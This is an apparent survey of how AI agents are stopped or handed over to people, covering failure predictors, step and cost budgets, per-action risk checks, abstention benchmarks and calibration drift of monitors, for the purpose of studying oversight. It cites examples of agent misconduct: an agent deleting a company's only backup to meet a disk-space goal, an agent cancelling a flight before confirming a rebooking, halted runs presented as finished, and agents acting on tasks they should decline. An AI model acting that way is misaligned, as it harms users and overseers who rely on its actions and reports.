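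Huq and colleagues trained models to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention, because users did not intervene at most steps. The model's F1 score for interventions was 0.302, compared with 0.257 for asking the user at every step. This score combines the share of predicted interventions that were real with the share of real interventions that were predicted. The model provides some information about when users will intervene, but it is a weak predictor.

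They then built the model into a browser extension called PlowPilot, which asks the user only when the model predicts the user will intervene. Sixteen people rated it on six questions, including whether their effort was justified and whether the agent followed their preferences. Their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than the original participants' ratings of the same agent without the model. This result is preliminary because only four of the 16 had used the older version, nobody was randomly assigned to a version, and the ratings don't measure whether users completed more tasks.

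A handoff can also be temporary. In the recordings, some users fixed a step or two and gave control back to the agent, while others finished the task themselves. Brief help can be the better choice. Suppose the agent in the running example has a 50% chance of success, and $1 of a person's time would raise it to 80%. Assuming failures do no damage, the run is worth $4.50 if the agent continues alone, $5.50 if the person takes over, and $6.50 if the person helps and hands it back.

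### Predicted failure and predicted harm

The formula's $D$ covers damage from failed runs but not from successful ones. An agent told to free 20 gigabytes of disk space can do so by deleting the only backup of the company's accounts. The run passes its test, and a good success predictor will have given it a high score throughout. By contrast, an agent that looks for a restaurant with free parking and finds none has failed without doing any harm. Raising the cutoff would send more failed restaurant searches to a person and still not stop the agent from deleting the backup.

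Preventing such harm takes a separate check on each action. *CORA* provides one for agents that operate mobile phones. A trained model called the Guardian takes the user's goal, the current screen, recent history and the exact action the agent proposes, and estimates the risk of carrying it out. The exact action matters because the same screen can have both a "Cancel" and a "Confirm Transfer" button. Actions with an estimated risk below a cutoff go ahead. For the others, a second model recommends that the agent think again, abandon the task or ask the user to confirm.

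The cutoff comes from conformal risk control, with a target of keeping harmful executed actions to 5% of all proposed actions. In a test on 1,075 held-out actions, the system carried out 89.95% of them, and 2.42% of all proposed actions were both harmful and carried out. The target applies to single actions, not whole runs. If 2.42% of an agent's actions were harmful and the errors were independent, 39% of 20-action runs would include at least one harmful action. Ordinary phone use probably offers fewer chances to do harm, but an operator should still consider run length when choosing the target.

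CORA's other results are mixed. It sent 19.23% of steps to the second model on 150 tasks designed to tempt the agent into harm, compared with 0.42% on 150 harmless tasks. But on MobileRisk, a benchmark from another group, it flagged 53.92% of safe cases as well as 76.47% of unsafe ones. The paper's "goal achievement rate" is the share of steps the system allowed, so it doesn't measure whether users achieved their goals. In a small test that did measure this, the agent completed eight of 20 ordinary tasks with CORA and six without.

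### Weighing likelihood by consequence

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates the chance that an action is wrong from how bad the error would be. CORA combines the two in a single score. A read-only search and an irreversible money transfer may both have a 20% chance of error, but only the transfer deserves a person's attention.

CASEL multiplies the chance of error by the consequence to get a risk, then chooses the option with the lowest total penalty. The options include running the action directly, verifying it automatically, trying it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) and asking a person to approve it. Each option's total penalty is the risk that remains plus penalties for the check and any human time. With the paper's basic settings and a 20% chance of error, an action with a consequence of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 should run directly. A reversible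 action with a consequence of 0.4 should go to a sandbox, where its total penalty is 0.045, compared with 0.080 for running it directly. An irreversible action with a consequence of 0.9 should go to a person.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with 20-action runs in which 14% of actions were irreversible. The table compares ways of choosing which actions to check. All except "no checks" used the same amount of computation. A harmful run has at least one wrong action with serious consequences.

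| Actions chosen by | Harmful runs | Runs with no wrong action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 29.48% | 0% |
| Chance of error | 14.75% | 48.79% | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.38% | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| Chance of error times consequence | 5.82% | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 47.01% | 8.7% |

Choosing handovers by the chance of error gave the most runs without a mistake, but about twice as many harmful runs as CASEL. A trigger based on predicted success would probably prevent even less harm, because it predicts the outcome of the whole run rather than whether the next action is wrong.

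Simply multiplying the two quantities prevented slightly more harm than CASEL but sent 45% more actions to a person. CASEL is therefore preferable mainly when people's time is scarce. Most of its advantage over choosing by the chance of error came from choosing the check based on whether the action could be undone. When CASEL could only verify actions automatically, 15.53% of runs were harmful.

These figures depend on assumptions about how well the checks work. The simulation assumes, for example, that human approval removes 96% of errors, which a tired reviewer is unlikely to achieve. Harmful runs rose from 7.02% to 21.0% when every check was only half as effective as CASEL assumed, and to 18.8% when CASEL underestimated consequences by half. The ranking of methods stayed mostly the same under such changes, but an operator can't use the simulated rates to predict the harm in a real system.

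### Tasks an agent can't do and tasks it shouldn't do

An agent may need to stop because it lacks the means to do the task, or because doing the task would be a mistake. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built a benchmark that includes both cases, with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two versions in each pair differ by a single change to the request, the environment or the tools. The agent should act on one version and decline or ask for clarification on the other.

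The benchmark has eight kinds of obstacle. Missing tools and tool failures make a task impossible for the agent. Missing details, ambiguous requests, conflicting instructions and conflicting evidence leave it without enough information to know what the user wants or what is true. In the remaining two kinds, high stakes and risks that emerge during the run, the agent may be able to act but shouldn't on its own authority.

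A success predictor could plausibly learn to recognise impossible tasks, since those runs fail. It is much less likely to catch a dangerous task that the agent can complete. A stronger model, or a person with the right access, may solve a task that was beyond the agent. But if the task shouldn't be done, a stronger model may just do it more reliably. The handoff formula also doesn't apply in that case, because success has a negative value. Someone with the authority to refuse has to decide whether the task should go ahead.

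Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on paired versions of tasks, one that the agent should act on and one that it should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models stayed below 50%. Always acting or always declining would score zero, and acting at random would score at most 25%. The tests predate the paper's submission in May 2026, so newer models may do better. But the ability to decline was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so general improvement alone may not be enough. An operator shouldn't rely on the agent to request a handoff.

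Some agents recognised the problem only after acting. Asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, one agent cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and then reported that it couldn't rebook. A person who takes over at that point has to find a seat for a stranded traveller. If the agent had checked for a seat before cancelling, it could have handed over while the traveller still had a flight, and the person would have had only a quick decision to make.

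### What a handoff must contain

None of these studies tests which information helps a person most after a handoff, but their results suggest what to include.

The person needs the user's original request in full, since the agent's summary may leave out a condition the agent overlooked. They also need a list of the changes the agent has made in the outside world, with any that can't be undone marked. The system should take this list from its log of tool calls instead of the agent's memory. The agent's explanation is still useful, but the system should label it as the agent's view, because it may mislead a person as it can mislead another model.

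An alarm that contains only a score, such as 0.31, doesn't show the person what to do. The output of CORA's second model is more useful because it includes a reason for stopping, the type of harm and a recommended next step. A success predictor usually gives no reason for its score, but the system can at least show the steps at which the score fell, along with any errors or repeated actions. The handoff should also state whether the person needs to supply missing information, take over the work or decide whether the task should go ahead. If the task is urgent, the handoff should include a deadline so that the person can choose which request to answer first.

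For the flight, a usable handoff could be quite short:

> **Request:** Cancel the 14:10 flight and book a window seat on the next departure.
> **Changes so far:** None. The 14:10 booking is still valid.
> **Problem:** The next departure, at 16:30, has only aisle seats.
> **Decision needed by 13:00:** Take an aisle seat at 16:30, take a window seat at 18:40, or keep the 14:10 flight.
> **After you choose:** The agent can complete the booking, or you can do it yourself.

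While it waits for an answer, the agent can keep looking for a window seat and withdraw the question if one becomes available. It must not cancel the original flight.

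## Comparing the trigger with a fixed step budget

A success predictor needs labelled runs, calibration and upkeep. A limit on steps or money needs much less, and many operators already have one. So a predictor is worth building only if it does better than a well-chosen limit.

### How limits work in agent software

Agents often run under several limits at once. The coding runs that Liang and colleagues recorded were limited to 100 turns, two hours, and spending of $9 for GPT-5.6 Luna or $26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The spending limits were very loose, since Luna's runs on SWE-bench Verified cost about seven cents on average. ReAct, an early design for agents that alternate between reasoning and acting, allowed only five to seven steps because its designers found that more didn't help. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search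 agents separate allowances for searches and page visits, and ended the run when either ran out.

A money limit is harder to enforce exactly than a step limit, because nobody knows the price of a model call until it ends. *TESTEVO-BENCH* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) checked spending after each call, so the last call could go over the limit. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) checked before each call. Its program estimates the size of the next request, adds 512 tokens for the answer, and blocks the call if the total would exceed the limit. If a call still goes over, the program ends the run and ignores the answer.

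Systems also differ in what they do with unfinished work. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, submits whatever edits exist when a run exceeds its dollar limit, while other systems count the run as a failure. If the agent has already fixed the bug and is running one more test, discarding its edits turns a success into a false alarm. This can affect many runs. Nabi and colleagues cite evaluations in which nearly half the runs of some agents ended at the cost limit or with an error.

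### A budget as a trigger

A budget is a trigger whose failure score is the amount spent so far and whose cutoff is the limit. The earlier measures therefore apply to it. If a run left alone would have total length $T$, and the limit is $L$, then

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \Pr[T > L \mid \text{success}], \qquad \text{failure capture} = \Pr[T > L \mid \text{failure}].$$

Checking a step budget more often doesn't produce more false alarms, as it does with a predictor, because the step count only rises. A budget is also easy to calibrate, because a successful run's highest score is its total length. For example, with 59 successful past runs and a 5% false-alarm target, the binomial method sets the limit at the length of the longest of those runs.

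The earlier cost rule also determines the best limit. If the operator knows only how much has been spent on a run, they should stop it once runs that have lasted that long succeed too rarely to justify their remaining cost. This limit helps only if the chance of success falls as runs get longer. If an agent that has taken 40 steps is still as likely to succeed as it was at the start, and would cost no more to finish than it would have then, a 40-step limit has no advantage.

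A budget also can't stop a run before it reaches the limit. Suppose that in the running example, 30 of the 600 good runs and 160 of the 400 failing runs last more than 40 steps. A 40-step budget produces the same four outcome counts as the predictor and the same point on a risk-coverage curve. If the stopped runs would have lasted 60 steps on average, the budget saves an average of 20 steps per stopped run, while a predictor that stops the same runs at step 25 saves 35. An operator can see this difference by plotting tasks solved against total spending, with one curve for different step limits and another for different predictor cutoffs.

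### What a fair comparison requires

The recorded runs should continue well past any limit the operator wants to test. Runs cut off at 50 steps can't show what would have happened with a 60-step limit. The cutoff also causes some of their failures, so a predictor trained on these runs partly learns to recognise when a run is about to hit the limit.

The operator should choose the trigger's cutoff and the step budget using the same past runs, then test both on the same new tasks. If the predictor is tuned on hundreds of runs but the budget is a round number, such as 50 steps, the comparison mostly measures how well that number was chosen. If the predictor's inputs include the type of task, the budget should also have a separate limit for each type.

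The two policies should be compared either at the same false-alarm rate, where the cheaper one is better, or at the same total spending, where the one that solves more tasks is better. Matching the false-alarm rates requires measuring them on the new tasks, because they can be far from the nominal target, as StopLoss's were on SWE-bench Pro.

The comparison should include the overhead of each policy's checks, though a fixed step budget adds almost none. Both policies should also treat unfinished work the same way. If runs stopped by the budget submit their existing edits but runs stopped by the predictor discard them, the comparison will favour the budget for reasons unrelated to prediction.

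The test should include a third policy that stops a run when either the predictor or the step budget says to stop. Two triggers that each stop 5% of good runs will together stop between 5% and 10%, so the operator has to recalibrate them to stop 5% combined. A more flexible version varies the predictor's cutoff with the number of steps taken. If the combination does no better than the budget alone, the predictor isn't adding anything useful.

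### What tight limits cost

In TESTEVO-BENCH, an agent sees a recent change to a Java program and must write or update the program's tests. A new test counts as a success if it passes on the new code and fails on the old code. Wang and colleagues ran the agents with a $3 limit per task, then calculated the results for lower limits by treating every run that cost more than the limit as a failure. The table shows the results for new tests. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of successes that would have counted as failures under a $1 limit.

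| Agent | Average cost | Success at $3 | Success at $1 | Success at $0.50 | Successes lost at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.88 | 70.6% | 44.2% | 21.6% | 37% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.33 | 71.3% | 69.8% | 59.3% | 2% |
| SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | $1.77 | 59.5% | 18.8% | 3.0% | 68% |
| SWE-agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.49 | 63.5% | 59.1% | 49.4% | 7% |

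A $1 limit barely reduces Gemini CLI's performance but greatly reduces Claude Code's, although the two agents do equally well with $3. A dollar limit copied from one agent to another can therefore have a very different false-alarm rate.

For Claude Code, the $1 limit would also have made each success more expensive. About 31% of its runs cost more than $1. If those runs had stopped at exactly $1, total spending would have fallen by about 20%, but successes would have fallen by 37%, so each successful test would have cost over a quarter more. A real limit might lose fewer successes, because some of the stopped agents would already have written a usable test. The limits were also round numbers, and a tuned limit might do better.

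Nabi and colleagues enforced their limits in live runs. An open model with 30 billion parameters repaired short Python programs, and after each attempt it received only the number of hidden tests its program had passed. The main experiment covered 136 tasks, with four runs per task in each condition. A limit of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, reduced the share of runs solved from 73.5% to 53.5% and the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, a nearly twelvefold reduction.

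This is a good result for an operator with a fixed budget and an endless supply of tasks, but it looks much worse for one with a fixed list of tasks. The published figures work out to about 47,000 tokens saved for each solution the limit lost. At $1 per million tokens, that is less than five cents, and few operators would give up a working repair to save that little.

A looser limit would probably have been a better tradeoff. The runs without the 1,532-token limit still had a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and 136 of the 544 runs reached it. These and the 73.5% that succeeded make up nearly all the runs, so the agent apparently either solved a task or kept trying until it hit the ceiling. The 136 runs must therefore have used most of the tokens. For an agent like this, the number of tokens used is an excellent predictor of failure, and a limit of several thousand tokens might have kept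 most of the reduction in token use. On a second, smaller set of programs, the agent succeeded in 63.0%, 70.8% and 82.4% of runs under limits that allowed one, two and four attempts, respectively.

### Telling the agent its budget

An agent told its token limit might plan better and lose fewer tasks. Nabi and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence stating the limit to the agent's instructions. Since any extra sentence can change a model's behaviour, they also tested a placebo, a neutral sentence of similar length saying the task was part of a batch of evaluations. All three groups below had the same 1,532-token limit.

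| Added sentence | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| None | 53.5% |
| Placebo | 60.7% |
| Statement of the limit | 57.9% |

Stating the limit resulted in a success rate 2.8 percentage points below the placebo's (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). Without the placebo group, it would have seemed to raise success by 4.4 points. With a tighter limit, success was 4.2 points lower than with the placebo (−8.1 to −0.2). A running countdown of the remaining tokens did no better than a neutral message repeated just as often.

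This result is limited evidence, because the agent had no tools and wrote a complete new program every turn, so it had few ways to use the information. Larger models working on whole code repositories might respond differently. The gain from the placebo is also hard to explain, and Nabi and colleagues tested only one wording of the placebo.

Search agents have more choices about how to use a budget. Liu and colleagues built Budget Tracker, which adds a message after every tool result with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. Its instructions also include advice on how to act when the budget is large or nearly gone. The tracker raised average accuracy over three runs by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. The last column is calculated.

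| Agent | Allowance per tool | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the tracker with an allowance of 10 matched the plain agent with an allowance of 100 at 31.3% lower cost. But the plain agent with an allowance of 10 cost even less overall, and slightly less per correct answer. The tracker's advantage over it was finding more answers for a little more money.

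The plain agent in this comparison received no extra message, so some of the tracker's gain could be the kind of placebo effect Nabi and colleagues found. Raising a limit may have little effect on an agent that stops on its own, since the plain agent used an average of only 14 searches when allowed 100.

### Has a predictor beaten a budget?

In StopLoss, Liang and colleagues tested a baseline that resembles a step budget, with the step number alone as the failure score. Its tier AUC was between 0.471 and 0.528, about the same as guessing. This result does not show that a step budget is useless.

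Tier AUC compares only moments at which runs have spent similar amounts. Those moments tend to have similar step numbers, so the measure removes nearly all the information a budget uses. An AUC calculated at a single step would remove the rest, because a budget would give every run the same score and its AUC would be exactly 0.5. A budget works by separating long runs from short ones, and failed runs were longer than successful ones in all four of the study's settings. Comparison with this baseline therefore shows only that the monitor gets some information from the transcript beyond the amount spent.

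Liang and colleagues give no results for stopping at a fixed number of steps or dollars. Their objection to such limits, that they can cut off a run that would eventually pass, also applies to their own monitor. On SWE-bench Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor lost 28% of good runs and was calculated to save about 45% of spending after the cost of its checks. Their recorded runs could fairly easily be used to test a step limit that also loses 28% of good runs. If that limit saved 45% or more, the trained monitor would be unnecessary in that setting.

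In the FailFast experiments, the monitor and a control that used only the step count stopped equal shares of runs and were right equally often, but the monitor saved more tokens. This is evidence that a predictor can save more tokens than a step budget by stopping runs earlier, even when it is no better at choosing which runs to stop. The comparison covers only one agent at one setting, and the thresholds were chosen on the same runs used to report the results.

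Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested a mixture of the two approaches, in which the agent's own model predicts whether it will finish within a budget. They recorded runs by five models, then went back to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks came from SWE-bench, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, question answering with a search tool, and a simulated warehouse business.

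Averaged across environments, stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered success rates by a reported 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The results varied widely between environments. For GPT-5.2 Instant, the saving was 90.9% in the warehouse, 19.5% on SWE-bench and zero in the search environment, where runs were very short.

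The warehouse results are also the least natural, because warehouse runs have no pass or fail verdict. Lin and colleagues instead gave each recorded run a cash target and resource limits, chosen so that half the runs would meet them. GPT-5.2 Instant wrongly answered "impossible" at 176 checks on runs that did meet them. The reported false-abort rate of 13.8% is a share of checks, but one mistaken abort ends the whole run. Each run had ten checks, so the 176 mistakes affected at least 18 (28%) of the 64 successful runs.

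The SWE-bench results are more encouraging. The rule caused no false aborts for any of the five models and saved 7.0% to 50.7% of the tokens in failed runs. But each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs, and the rule stopped 5 to 12 of them.

Lin and colleagues didn't compare this policy with a lower fixed limit, which might have done well because the models predicted failure so late. On runs that were going to fail, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The savings also leave out the computation needed to query the model at every turn. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with a simple extrapolation that assumes spending continues at its average rate so far. The models usually predicted occupancy better, but the extrapolation was often about as good for total cost.

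The FailFast control is the closest of these comparisons to a fair test, and it favours the predictor. None of these studies compares a predictor with a budget on new tasks with both cutoffs fixed in advance, or tests the two together. Until one does, an operator with a few hundred recorded runs can learn more by spending an afternoon replaying them than from the published AUCs.

### Work after the task is done

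Agents also waste money after they have succeeded, for example by rerunning tests on code that already works. A failure predictor won't stop this, because the run looks promising. A step budget stops it only if the run reaches the limit.

*Done, But Still Working* reports that stopping SWE-agent after two passes cut costs by 54.2% and lowered success by 2.8 percentage points. By the earlier formula, this reduces the cost per solved task unless the agent originally solved fewer than about 5% of its tasks. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which uses experience from earlier runs to decide when to stop writing and selecting patches, cut costs by 19% to 55%.

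These savings may be easier to obtain than those from predicting failure. An agent that has finished its work often leaves direct evidence, such as a passing test, whereas a failing agent may look no different from one that is about to succeed. The main risk is that the visible tests miss a problem the agent would have fixed if it had kept working.

An operator could use the same predictor to stop runs that are likely to fail and runs that have finished their work. The StopLoss monitor already learns a "deliver" label for the last two steps of successful runs, but Liang and colleagues use only its "abort" score to stop runs. If an operator adds a rule for stopping finished runs, the comparison should apply it to both the trigger and the budget. Otherwise, the budget may look better than it is because it also ends runs that had nothing left to do.

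### Keeping a budget as a backstop

Even a predictor that beats every budget in replays still needs a limit as a backup, because predictors can fail silently. Many of the PrefixGuard monitors never raised an alarm, and StopLoss stopped none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 99 failing runs on SWE-bench Verified. Without another limit, a failing agent could keep running indefinitely under such a monitor.

A budget limits the loss no matter how wrong the predictor is. With a $5 limit per run, 1,000 runs cost at most $5,000, plus any overshoot on the last calls. A false-alarm guarantee doesn't limit the loss this way, because it doesn't restrict how many failing runs the trigger misses or how long they last.

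A backstop should be much looser than a budget meant to save money. The operator might let the predictor stop 4.5% of successful runs and the backstop 0.5%, which keeps the total at or below 5% whether or not they stop the same runs. Confirming a rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence takes about 600 successful runs. An operator with fewer can start with a limit of, say, twice the length of the longest successful run on record. The results for Claude Code and Gemini CLI suggest that the operator needs to recalculate the limit when the agent changes.

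The system should also reserve enough of its budget to finish cleanly. If it uses its whole budget on another attempt, it may be unable to save the edits, run the tests once more or prepare a handoff.

At least one of the limits should be on elapsed time. An agent waiting for a frozen program takes no steps and uses no tokens, so it will never exhaust a step or token budget. The predictor won't stop the run either, because it only checks the run again after the next step.

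## Checking that the trigger still works after deployment

Every threshold guarantee, including the one for Ruan and colleagues' cascade, assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs. This assumption often fails in live use because the operator switches to a new agent model, users bring harder tasks, runs get longer and so pass through more checks, or somebody changes a tool and the agent gets error messages that are new to the predictor.

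Such a change may shift all the scores, so the old cutoff stops too many runs or too few even if the predictor still ranks runs as well as before. Recalibrating the cutoff on new runs fixes this. A change may also make the predictor worse at telling successful runs from failing ones, in which case it usually needs retraining. AUC detects worse ranking but not a shift in all the scores.

### The same threshold on two benchmarks

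StopLoss provides the clearest example of a threshold that didn't transfer between benchmarks. It ranked GPT-5.6 Luna's runs about equally well on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but the same threshold stopped 1.0% of good runs on Verified and 27.8% on Pro.

Liang and colleagues set the threshold using 90 successful runs on SWE-rebench, the collection of programming tasks that also supplied the training data, rather than runs on either benchmark. They allowed the threshold to stop at most four of the 90 runs. Bad luck in that sample can't explain the result on Pro, because about 25 of the runs would have reached the threshold if the true false-alarm rate on SWE-rebench had been 27.8%.

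Liang and colleagues suggest two causes, extra checks and higher scores for successful runs. The extra checks alone can't explain much. If three checks together stop 1.0% of successful runs, and their errors are independent, it would take nearly 100 checks to stop 27.8%, but a typical successful run on Pro has four. The calibration runs, which were used to set the threshold, averaged 3.9 checks, so most successful runs on Pro probably weren't checked much more often.

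The general-purpose judges provide further evidence because they were given the same windows at the same checks, and their thresholds were set on the same 90 runs.

| Monitor | Good runs stopped, Verified | Good runs stopped, Pro | Failing runs stopped, Verified | Failing runs stopped, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss, main version | 1.0% | 27.8% | 5.0% | 43.5% |
| StopLoss, based on Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 16.0% | 5.0% | 37.7% |
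| StopLoss, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.0% | 25.7% | 5.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.2% | 13.2% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5% | 20.8% | 24.4% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.2% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 14.5% |

All three trained monitors stopped far more runs on Pro, both successful and failing, as would happen if their scores rose across the board. The judges changed much less, although they had just as many extra chances to raise an alarm. The monitors may have learned to treat signs of difficult work as signs of failure, and successful runs on a harder benchmark would show more of those signs. But the comparison with the judges isn't conclusive, because extra checks add more alarms when a monitor's scores fluctuate more between checks.

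Liang and colleagues could settle the question with the scores they recorded. They could first count how many good runs on each benchmark reach the cutoff at step 5. Every run has had exactly one check by then, so any difference between benchmarks comes from the scores. They could then apply the cutoff to only the first three checks of every run and see how much of the gap remains. If run length is the main cause, an operator could limit the number of checks or use stricter cutoffs for later ones. If the scores have shifted, the operator would need calibration runs from the new tasks.

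The monitor ranked runs less accurately after the agent was switched from GPT to Claude. At step 8 on Verified, its ordinary AUC was 0.627 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.578 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recalibrating the threshold on Claude's runs couldn't fix the ranking.

### Errors that cancel in a benchmark score

An operator who adopts a new agent may have recorded runs only from other agents. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained predictors on other agents' runs to make benchmarks cheaper to run. One set of decision trees predicts success and another predicts failure, using the agent's actions, the text of the run and, where available, the benchmark's reference solution. When either prediction passes a confidence threshold, the system halts the run and records the prediction as the result.

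Shi and colleagues tested their method on one agent at a time after training it on the others. Across three benchmarks, the method saved 13% to 26% of steps, and 89% to 97% of its early verdicts were correct. On SWE-bench Verified, it changed an agent's measured success rate by only 1.1 percentage points on average and left the ranking of the 16 agents almost unchanged.

Part of this accuracy comes from errors that cancel each other out. The published figures for SWE-bench Verified imply the following numbers for an average agent on the 500 tasks.

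| | Confidence threshold 0.95 | Confidence threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs halted as successes | 102 | 250 |
| Of these, actually failures | 6 | 29 |
| Runs halted as failures | 72 | 145 |
| Of these, actually successes | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong verdicts | 8 | 47 |
| Net change in the number of tasks counted as solved | +4 | +11 |

With the looser threshold, 47 verdicts are wrong, but the overall score rises by only 11 tasks, or 2.2 percentage points, because the errors mostly cancel out. That may be good enough for a developer testing whether a new prompt helps. In live use, the errors don't cancel out, because 18 users lose their solutions when their successful runs are halted, and 29 others, whose failing runs are halted as successes, receive unfinished work that the system describes as finished. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for development and say that published benchmark scores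 should still come from complete runs.

The failure predictor alone looks more suitable as a live trigger. At the 0.95 threshold, it stopped 14.4% of runs, 96.7% of them correctly, and saved 15.4% of steps. But it was trained on runs by 15 other agents on the same benchmark, and a company won't have comparable data for its new bug reports.

EarlyEval also tested changes to the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the predictors saved 25.4% of steps on agents with unfamiliar models but only 7.0% on agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, using the same threshold. The failure predictor stopped 19.3% of runs with unfamiliar models and 5.1% with unfamiliar scaffolds, though its alarms were no less accurate. Removing a scaffold from training may have removed more data than removing a model, which would explain part of the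 drop. Even so, an operator should treat a new scaffold as seriously as a new model.

### How calibration varies between agents

A predictor can work well on average over 16 agents but badly for one of them. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) looked for such cases in 4,989 public runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, using a version of EarlyEval's design without reference solutions. Cao trained the predictors on nine agents, applied them to the tenth, and compared their confidence when they stopped a run with the share of predictions that were right.

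The predictors halted 357 runs as failures with an average confidence of 96%, but only 85% of those runs failed. Of the 52 wrong predictions, 25 were for one agent, Gemini 3 Pro. Cao excluded this agent from the main comparisons because all its test runs were recorded as successes, so its calibration couldn't be compared with the other agents'. Without it, 92% of the failure predictions were right.

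A predictor trained on weak agents will expect too many failures from a strong one, so Cao also adjusted the scores using each agent's actual success rate. This reduced the overall gap between confidence and accuracy for failure predictions from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from Gemini 3 Pro, because the gap for the nine other agents, calculated from the published counts, was already about 4.2 points before the correction. The correction requires the new agent's true success rate, which an operator won't know at first.

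Cao then tested whether the errors came from the agents or from retraining the predictor each time. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, Cao trained one predictor on the other eight agents and applied it to both agents in the pair. The two agents' calibration gaps usually differed little, with a median difference of 1.8 points for success predictions and 3.9 for failure predictions. Neither met the standard Cao had set in advance for a broad difference between agents.

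The predictor was still overconfident about GPT-5 mini's successes, by a median of 13.8 points, and about Claude Opus 4.6's failures, by 11.1 points. Both errors had the same direction in every usable pairing, but the pairings reuse the same test runs, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5 mini's error grew with a stricter threshold, from 11.3 points at 0.90 to 17.0 at 0.975. In the initial audit, the predictor had stopped only 41 of Claude Opus 4.6's runs as failures.

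Neither error clearly appeared on TerminalBench, where the predictor never halted a GPT-5 mini run as a success. It halted 45 Claude Opus 4.6 runs as failures, with an estimated error of 6.2 points, but the 95% interval ran from −10.9 to 25.6. We don't know whether the errors occur with these agents in general or only on one benchmark. Cao recommends checking calibration on each new agent before using early stopping aggressively, but didn't test any way to correct poor calibration.

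### Adjusting the threshold for drift

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, try to account for drift, meaning gradual or sudden change in the runs, when they set the threshold. Their method gives each step of a run a risk score $S_j$ and combines them into one score for the run:

$$S = 1 - \prod_{j}(1 - S_j).$$

Twenty steps with a risk of 0.05 each give a combined score of 0.64. The system accepts a run if its score is low enough and otherwise intervenes, for example by searching again or asking a person. Conformal risk control sets the cutoff so that the share of all runs that are accepted but fail stays below a target $\alpha$. This guarantee holds only if past and future runs are exchangeable.

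When the runs have changed, the method gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. It also reports an effective sample size. If only ten of 1,000 past runs resemble the current ones, the threshold rests on about ten runs, however many the operator has stored. After an allowance for sampling error, the method can limit the risk to

$$\alpha + L\,W,$$

where $W$ is the distance between the current runs and the weighted past runs, and $L$ is the most that the risk can change per unit of distance. An operator doesn't know either number and has to estimate both. Opoku and Banahene therefore describe the result as a warning system rather than an exact guarantee, and point out that no method can certify the old risk level after a change without some assumption of this kind.

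In one simulated test with a target risk of 8%, the combined margin for drift and sampling error was 67.5 percentage points after conditions changed. Adding this margin to the target gives an upper limit of about 75%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee but is a clear sign that the old runs no longer apply. The system kept the actual risk at 0.3% by intervening on 97.7% of runs.

In a more realistic test, an agent searched public text and used a simple counting tool. After the tasks became harder, 5.5% of runs were accepted but failed, compared with 22.9% for a fixed threshold on the same kind of score. The 5.5% rate met the 8% target, but the system accepted only 13.6% of runs, so about 40% of the accepted runs failed. That failure rate would not satisfy an operator who cares about selective risk. Opoku and Banahene haven't tested the method on production traffic, and they warn that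 the distance can look small if it leaves out whatever has changed, such as a new way for a tool to fail.

A simpler warning sign is the share of runs that the trigger stops, which an operator can see without knowing any outcomes. StopLoss stopped 2% of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on Verified and 33% on Pro. A jump like that should prompt an investigation, but the operator needs outcomes to tell whether more runs are failing or the threshold has become too low.

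### A stopped run has no outcome

Once the trigger is live, the operator can't find out whether a stopped run would have succeeded. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether applicants repay only if it lends them money. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. The central difficulty, according to D'Amour's *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

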